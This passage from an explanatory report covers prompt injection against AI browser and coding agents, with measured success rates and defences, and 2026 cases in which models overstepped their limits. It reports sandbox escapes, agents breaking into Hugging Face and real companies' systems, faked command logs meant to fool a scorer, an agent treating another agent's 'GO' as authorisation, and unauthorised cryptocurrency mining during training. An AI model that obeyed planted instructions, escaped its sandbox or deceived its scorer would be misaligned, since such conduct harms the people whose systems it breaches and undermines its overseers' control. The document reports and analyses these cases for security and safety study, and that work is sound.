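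Brave gains when people distrust rival browsers, but Perplexity acknowledged this flaw, and Brave later found similar ones elsewhere. Sahib concludes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the whole industry is exposed, and writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Brave had advised browser makers to separate the user's words from the page's text, check each action against the user's request, ask the user before anything sensitive such as sending an email, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Atlas launched with a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins. In that mode, the Reddit comment could not have made the agent read the user's Gmail, but the agent also could not have answered the user's email.

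In October of that year, Willison wrote that he was "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole" because such attacks were so easy to demonstrate. To decide whether to trust one of these agents, a user also needs to know how often the attacks succeed.

### What Anthropic measured

Researchers usually measure hijacking by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends as much on the attacker as on the model. Anthropic has changed its browser test several times, so the rows below are not comparable with each other. Opus, Sonnet, Haiku, Fable and Mythos are lines of Claude models, and higher numbers indicate newer models.

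| Test | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | A program that combines known techniques, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Attacks by professional testers, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
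| July 2026, same test | As above | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and reused, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% |

The August figures come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers. In one successful attack, an email claiming to be from the employer's security team got Claude to delete the user's mail without asking. In these tests the agent acted on its own, but in the pilot it asked for approval before high-risk actions by default. Willison (2025) still called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release an agent without complete protection.

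By November, Anthropic was testing with a more persistent attacker. The safeguards from the pilot's launch cut its success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, but improved safeguards cut it to 1.4 percent. Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, while warning that even a 1 percent rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, reports that no attack in that test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. Anthropic retired the test and hired professionals to write stronger attacks. Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025, failed against these 16.7 percent of the time. Some of the gap from 1.4 percent may come from other changes, because the newer test also let the model reason at length before acting and graded results differently. Even so, the 1.4 percent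 rate was not a lasting property of the product.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. In the July test described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, Opus 5 on its own resisted hijacking far better than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, was hijacked 29.7 percent of the time, while the cheaper Sonnet 5 was hijacked only 0.93 percent of the time. So resistance doesn't simply rise with general ability, and a customer cannot assume the most expensive model is the hardest to hijack.

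With safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood all 1,290 attempts when it reasoned before acting. Those were ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario are not independent. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a weakness in as many as 2.3 percent of similar situations. The result would be strong evidence of a true rate below about 0.25 percent only if all 1,290 attempts were independent. Neither figure covers attacks unlike the ones the testers wrote.

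### What a stronger attacker does to the figures

Anthropic's tests of coding agents show that the success rate of hijacking depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. It trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports that Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5 without prompt-injection filters. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, and at least once in each. The filters reduced its success rate to 18.21 percent.

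Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt risks detection. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93 percent as the everyday risk. They are weaker for products on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and study the product for months, as the EchoLeak team did with Microsoft's assistant.

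How often hijacking succeeds also depends on the setting, so a result from one setting may not apply to another. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

Comparisons between companies are harder to make, but Gray Swan runs a benchmark that includes several firms' models. It uses attacks from public contests in which people tried to hijack agents, keeping those that worked against many models. According to Anthropic's September card, an attacker given 15 tries has a 1.0 percent chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. The figure is 9.2 percent for the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. Anthropic excluded models that contestants had attacked directly, because the contest attacks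 fit those models too well. The gap suggests that training makes a difference. However, Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, and the benchmark covers coding, tool use and screen control rather than browsing specifically.

### Why one percent can be too much

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

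1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at almost no cost has about a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once. Ordinary software has no equivalent problem, since a correctly repaired database rejects malicious entries however many times an attacker tries.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can mislead in both directions. Suppose an attack works every time in 1 percent of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but an attacker facing a particular victim gains nothing from trying again. Test results fall between this case and full independence. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent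 with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. Opus 4.8's failures were also clustered in Anthropic's July browser test. With ten attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been spread evenly.

Repetition is more dangerous than the formula suggests when an attacker can see why one attempt failed and improve the next, as Shade does. But a company that notices a run of suspicious messages can block the sender, so later attempts never reach the model.

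An attacker may also try many people once instead of one person many times. If someone sends a planted email to 1,000 inboxes and each agent has a 1 percent chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is ten. Copies of the same model are likely to react to the same email in similar ways. This doesn't change the average, but it means the attacker may get nobody on most days and a very large number on one. Brundage and colleagues made a similar point in 2018 about robots running identical software.

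### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers train models to put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and to give no authority to text from tools. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. When a new attack beats a current model, the company adds it to a library for training later models and filters.

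This training needs no extra software when the agent runs, and it doesn't limit the agent's tasks. It probably accounts for much of the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, since both figures were measured without safeguards. But it only makes the model less likely to obey a planted sentence. Ye and colleagues found that the models they studied responded more to how text sounded than to the tag around it. A model trained too hard to distrust outside text may also ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow.

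Ranking instructions by source does little when hostile text is attributed to the wrong source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, identifies these as instructions in text that users paste in themselves. For example, when a worker pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the supplier's words get the same rank as the user's own.

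### Filtering what comes in and what goes out

A filter is a separate classifier that monitors the agent. Anthropic uses two kinds. Its "probes" scan each web page or email before Claude acts on it, and if one detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the text with suspicion. The other classifier compares the action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. An attacker has to get past both. In the July test, this combination, which Anthropic calls auto mode, reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5 percent of attempts to 1 of 1,290.

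The check on actions is the more promising half because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her inbox, sending the payroll file to a stranger is suspicious whatever the email said. The check works less well when the harmful action resembles the task. If she asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices, a payment to a false account number looks like what she wanted.

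A strict filter interrupts honest work, and users who have to approve harmless actions all day stop reading the requests, but a lax one lets persistent attackers through. When Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, safeguards lowered the rate at which attackers succeeded within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, according to VentureBeat. A filter trained on known attacks may also miss new ones, as Microsoft's did when the EchoLeak team worded its commands as if for a human reader. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited in Anthropic's September card, found that attackers who adapted their methods could bypass defences that had looked strong against fixed lists of attacks.

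Safeguards can interfere with each other. When Anthropic's misuse filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the attacker's instructions. Those requests may have contained easier attacks, because the filters had removed the ones that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the rest. Still, the test shows that a defence against harmful users can expose a more vulnerable model to outside attackers. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

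### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the email

Training and filters are both meant to make a model less likely to obey injected instructions. Another approach is to design the software so that obeying them would achieve little. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL that takes this approach.

Suppose the bookkeeper types: "Send Tom the payroll file he asked for. His address is in Monday's meeting notes." An outsider has managed to add a line to the notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so the outsider's line can influence every later step. CaMeL works in a different order:

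1. A "privileged" model reads only the bookkeeper's request and writes a short program. The program has four steps: open the notes, find Tom's address in them, fetch the payroll file and send it to that address. This model never sees the notes.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
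4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who is allowed to read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in normal code. One rule might be that a file can go only to people who already have permission to read it.

An instruction in the notes to delete the inbox now does nothing, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. Simon Willison had proposed a similar division between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues saw that, with this division alone, the outsider could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the program would then send the payroll there without departing from its plan. With the labels, the interpreter stops and refers the decision to the bookkeeper, because the false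 address does not belong to anyone who may read the payroll. Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, the name Hardy gave his remedy for the confused deputy.

They tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that some of them had published in 2024. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat system, with 97 tasks for the agent and 629 cases in which planted text is meant to divert it. Such a benchmark has to measure usefulness as well as security, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing every task. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without any defence. The first version of the paper had reported 67 percent for CaMeL.

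Seven points is a modest loss in return for a guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the rules are right, and someone has to write them for every tool. It covers what the agent does, not what it tells the user, so planted text can still put a false statement into a summary. If the rules often stop the program to ask for approval, users may start approving everything. Running two models also takes more computing than running one.

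The bigger difficulty for a browser agent is the fixed plan. A person booking a flight decides what to click after seeing what the airline's page offers, and an agent often must too. AgentDojo's tools have set functions with predictable results, while a web page can contain anything. CaMeL can use its quarantined model to extract facts from the page, but it cannot choose the next step based on the page's content without losing the property that makes it secure. Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, one of several defences listed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such designs are better suited to routine office work, where someone can state the steps in advance, than to open-ended browsing.

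### Is the flaw permanent?

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but cannot remove it. The same month, OpenAI, which was selling a browser agent at the time, said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to a July 2026 article in The Decoder. OpenAI's admission carries some weight because the company had a commercial reason to say the opposite, though it also had a reason to lower customers' expectations.

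The case for optimism grew stronger in 2026. The same article from The Decoder included the suggestion that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, because no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the model was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cheaper models have since improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and screen control. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when it worked through a graphical screen.

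"Solved" is an overstatement, because the zero for Opus 5 applies with auto mode on, and without it the model obeyed 3.7 percent of the attacks. Much of this disagreement is about what would count as a solution. David C had in mind a fix like the one for SQL injection. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose agent, and the results from Gray Swan's stronger attacker suggest that current training does not provide one. The optimists mean that attacks can become rare enough to tolerate, as card fraud has. Banks accept some fraud because they can limit each loss and refund it. An agent's operator can cap payments in the same way, but cannot undo the leak of a medical record.

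Whether a given success rate is tolerable also depends on how much people use the agent and what they let it do. In August 2025 Claude's browser agent had 1,000 users, and Anthropic advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. A year later every paying customer could use it, and a classifier approved individual actions instead of the user, unless the user switched it off. Better defences made that expansion reasonable, but if attackers follow the users, the total number of successful attacks could rise even with a tenfold fall in the success rate.

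Published tests suggest that a browser agent with all its safeguards on is now hard to hijack with known attacks. Results looked nearly as good in November 2025, until testers improved their attacks. Anthropic's September card reports results for the stronger version of Shade only in coding, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the browser tests that recorded no successful attacks would still do so against that version.

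## Escape-like behaviour in tests and training

Hijacking a browser agent requires an outsider, but in 2026 several developers reported models that got past their limits without one, much as early writers on containment had predicted. These cases are the best evidence against the view that only the danger of hijacking came true, though the models acted on their own initiative far more in some cases than in others.

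| Case | Did anyone tell the model to break out? | What it was trying to do | What it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, reported April 2026 | Yes | Follow that instruction | The internet | None |
| OpenAI's models, July 2026 | No | Pass a hacking test | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Stolen credentials and some private data |
| ROME, reported December 2025 | No | Unclear; its task did not need it | An outside server and its developer's chips | Wasted computing |
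| Claude models, reported July 2026 | No | Win a hacking exercise it took for a simulation | Three organisations' real systems | Stolen credentials and exposed data |

### An escape that Anthropic asked for

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape its sandbox and then message the researcher in charge. Futurism reported that the model did both. It reached the internet through a system that should have connected only to a few approved services, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

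The model was carrying out an assigned task, as in the 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, so the result is very weak evidence of what it would choose to do. Some press accounts make this unclear. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) mentions the email and the unauthorised access but not the instruction, which makes the episode sound more like a rebellion than it was.

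According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the model then posted information on public websites about how it had breached the sandbox. Nobody had asked it to do this. The posts could have helped someone repeat the break-in, although no victim is known.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, nobody told the models to break out. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to customers' models because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

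Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

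The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mostly been given unintentionally impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

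The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test.

They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

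OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, which they called a "swarm". Others risked their own scores to run experiments for the group. This looks more like the early forecasts than ordinary cheating does, because the agents were gathering powers that might be useful later. But the group was not very coherent. Agents got in one another's way, and a few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

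The agents also learned to fake entries in the record of their own commands. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that such fakes appeared in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, and that all of them were small and easy to notice. He adds that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

One exchange during the attack resembled hijacking. An agent had stopped after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Prompt injection also works by getting a model to follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them, but here the source was another agent, not an outside attacker. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised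 instructions from other agents, which might also help against outsiders.

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have prevented much of this. When it repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also estimates that its monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. METR could not check it, because the safeguards were outside the scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed. METR also did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

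### Mining cryptocurrency during training

ROME is a programming agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes unsafe behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to high scores.

Early one morning, a burst of firewall alerts showed that the training servers had tried to reach parts of the internal network and that some of their traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an intruder or a wrong setting. But the violations kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in the training records when the agent was calling tools and running code. In the most striking episode, the agent opened a connection to an outside server that could have let someone past the firewall. It also diverted training chips to mining.

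ROME's instructions did not mention mining or outside connections, and its programming tasks did not require either. It is the closest case on record to a model pursuing an aim unrelated to its assignment. The team mentions higher running costs and possible legal trouble, but nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed.

The case is also the most thinly documented. The team gives no count of the episodes and doesn't quote the agent's reasoning. Mined coins have to be paid to somebody's account, and the team does not say whose. An agent that works on thousands of other people's code projects could start a mining program hidden in one of them without intending to mine anything, and the records the team describes would look much the same. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that mining was a means to something, but does not say what.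 Nothing in the report indicates that mining improved the agent's scores, so it may have been a stray action that training had not yet removed.

In response, the team treated escape and hijacking as one training problem and built examples that put temptations and planted instructions into ordinary tasks, paired with safe ways of completing them.

### Models that took the real world for a test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations while looking for a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests.

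The models didn't break through anything to get out, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal of its own. By the definitions used so far, these cases are closer to accident than to escape. They did more damage than the Mythos Preview episode, however, and the three models behaved differently when the evidence mounted that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 got into a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
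- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then used. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

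Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, but three incidents in three different tests can't establish a trend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later, much larger search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and no others of similar or worse severity.

A misleading prompt does not explain every case. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (about one in five), it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate for customers would presumably be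 lower.

### What low rates can show

Anthropic also measures how readily its models overstep when doing so is easy, by putting them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting the scenarios in which they use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

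Because the sandbox was weak, these figures reflect willingness more than skill. Willingness appears to have fallen by more than 90%, though not to zero. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

A model may behave better because it suspects a test. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" requires a system that hides hostile plans, but this problem can arise without hostility. A student may drive carefully during a driving test and speed on the way home without having planned to deceive anyone.

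Anthropic looks for such suspicion in automated audits of its models, using tools that examine their internal activity as well as what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. In 43 percent of the audits of Mythos 5.2, the judging model found that Mythos treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In a different test, the UK institute found that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

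Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *r*₁ the rate at which it oversteps in those scenarios, and *r*₀ the rate in the others. The measured rate *r* is then

*r* = *a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₀

The rate that matters for real use is *r*₀. If the model never oversteps when it suspects a test, *r*₁ is zero, and a measured rate of 3.1 percent means that *r*₀ is 3.1 percent divided by (1 − *a*). If the model suspects a test in 43 percent of scenarios, *r*₀ is about 5 percent, close to the measured rate. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios, *r*₀ is about 78 percent.

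The second figure is an extreme case rather than an estimate. The numbers come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or may not act on that belief. But the gap between 5 and 78 percent shows why the measured rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the suspicion affects behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often the suspicion occurs but offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changes what the model does.

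Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse, so it isn't obvious which way it skews test results. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after deciding that the internet it could see was fake. A model that thinks nothing is real has less reason to hold back, so some tests may exaggerate how far the same model would overstep when working for a customer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should act, calls for it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, Claude's suspicions would no longer affect test results.

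### Whether a model could keep itself running

None of the 2026 accounts reports that a model copied itself out of its developer's control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent commands to other companies' computers, but the models that chose those commands were still running on OpenAI's machines. Activity on the message board dropped as the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI could stop the remaining runs once it understood what was happening. To keep running after its operators tried to shut it down, a model would have to get its weights out, find computers powerful enough to run them, and pay for those computers.

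The UK institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested these abilities separately, by instructing models to obtain resources, get weights out, install them on new machines and stay there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when the institute used only the hardest versions. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

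Completing a whole task is harder than passing each of its stages separately. A model with an even chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 6 percent of the time if it had one attempt at each, though it could retry the stages that failed. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the complete task instead and reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded. The test setting was simpler than the real world, where a new copy would need money and somewhere to hide.

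Both sets of results are old, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Identity checks and a lack of money may still slow them down. When Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, it first tried to get a phone number. It couldn't find a free one and failed several times to raise the money to buy one. It then found an email provider that didn't require a number.

### Outside tests and training

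By early December 2026, no public report described a model that had escaped from its operators in ordinary customer use or set up a lasting copy of itself. In the nearest case, Booth reports, OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had shut down a model in internal use after finding that the model had escaped its sandbox. The disclosure came the day before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An unnamed employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company patches gaps as it finds them.

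Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found misconduct in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and this misconduct was aimed at finishing the user's task. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running attempts to evade oversight.

Companies may know of cases that the public does not. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large developers to disclose a critical incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet that threshold, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it. Of the three organisations that Claude models broke into, Anthropic had reached two when it published its account, and neither had detected the intrusion.

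## How common and how costly hijacking is

People who call hijacking the main danger of connecting AI models to the outside world may be counting flaws that researchers have found, attacks that outsiders have attempted, attacks that worked, or losses that victims have confirmed. EchoLeak is a flaw that, as far as anyone knows, outsiders have never tried to exploit. The attack on Cline counts in all four categories, though the loss was slight.

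Known flaws that allow hijacking clearly outnumber those that allow escape. By June 2025 Willison had listed 14 products with the same weakness, and researchers have kept finding more. But the number of known flaws depends on how many people look for them, and is weak evidence of what criminals do.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text written to steer AI models. They used about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, which keeps public copies of much of the web, and looked for 3,963 telltale phrases. Reviewers then discarded tutorials and articles that only quoted such phrases. Including results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages remained.

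Few of the people who wrote these instructions were trying to steal anything. More than half of the instructions were meant to spoil a model's output, usually with requests for random numbers or other nonsense. About 4,100 told models not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI to include a certain word in its reply. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Only 13 were attempts to get private data, and nine of those were just for the model's own standing instructions.

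About 81 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl archive came from site operators, who had planted them on their own pages. Under 2 percent came from visitors, who had planted them in places such as comments and forums, as Brave did when it attacked Comet. An operator who makes an uninvited scraper produce nonsense has technically hijacked it, but is mostly trying to keep it off the site.

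Google also scanned Common Crawl, whose monthly archives hold 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify their intent, and checked the results by hand. They found mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods others published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

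Security companies describe a more threatening web. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, argues that attackers have "actively weaponized" planted text. One of its 12 examples is an instruction to send $5,000 to an attacker's PayPal account. It also describes, outside those 12, a scam page for military glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. But in the company's data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 percent). Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use.

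Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal credentials. Both companies sell protection against attacks like these. Neither drew a random sample of the web, so their examples show what attackers try, but not how often.

### Attacks on coding agents

GitHub is a better place than the open web to hijack an agent that has valuable access, because projects there run agents that read strangers' bug reports and often hold credentials. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents.

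Of the 2,281 items confirmed to contain hidden text addressed to AI, two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. One account posted the same bait in eleven of its own repositories, so there were fewer attackers than attacks.

The study also shows how easily such counts can be inflated. Of the items the researchers reviewed by hand, their AI classifier had labelled 1,019 as attacks. The researchers upheld 32 of those and found the other 11 attacks among items the classifier had put in a milder category. If they had relied on the classifier, they would have reported nearly 24 times as many attacks.

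The 43 were more serious than most of what the web surveys found. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project's configuration. In one case, a bug report to Google's Gemini command-line tool contained a hidden order to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it. The total is probably too low, because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden instructions, not attacks written in plain view.

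### How many attempts work

Nobody has counted the successful hijackings in real use. The victim often doesn't know that a hijacking worked, though the attacker may. Researchers can instead replay planted text to models under controlled conditions.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models web pages with planted instructions and asked only for a summary. They tested 100 instructions, each in four page formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models reading plain text did so 8 percent of the time, and closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. No attack worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

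These figures allow a crude estimate for the open web. If an agent reads *N* pages, a share *q* of them carry a certain kind of instruction, and the agent obeys with probability *s*, the expected number of hijackings is

*N* × *q* × *s*

There were 13 attempts at data theft in 1.2 billion pages, and an agent had a 1.6 percent chance of obeying each one. At those rates, an agent would have to read about 6 billion random pages, on average, to be hijacked this way once.

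The estimate could be badly wrong for a real agent. *s* comes from a summarising task, not from an agent with tools. A search for known English phrases misses disguised instructions and most of those in other languages, and a site can show its planted text only to AI visitors. Attackers can also target their text by putting it where valuable agents will read it, such as on GitHub, or by emailing it to a chosen victim. None of these surveys covered private email, which is how EchoLeak's instructions arrived. Random browsing therefore appears to carry little risk of data theft, but the surveys are weak evidence that a finance director is safe from an attacker who has singled them out.

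Few successful hijackings with real victims are known. If the security companies are right about Cline, a model there obeyed a stranger's text. Nx and Binance count only under the wider definition of hijacking, which includes attackers who abused an AI tool from a computer they already controlled.

### Misuse

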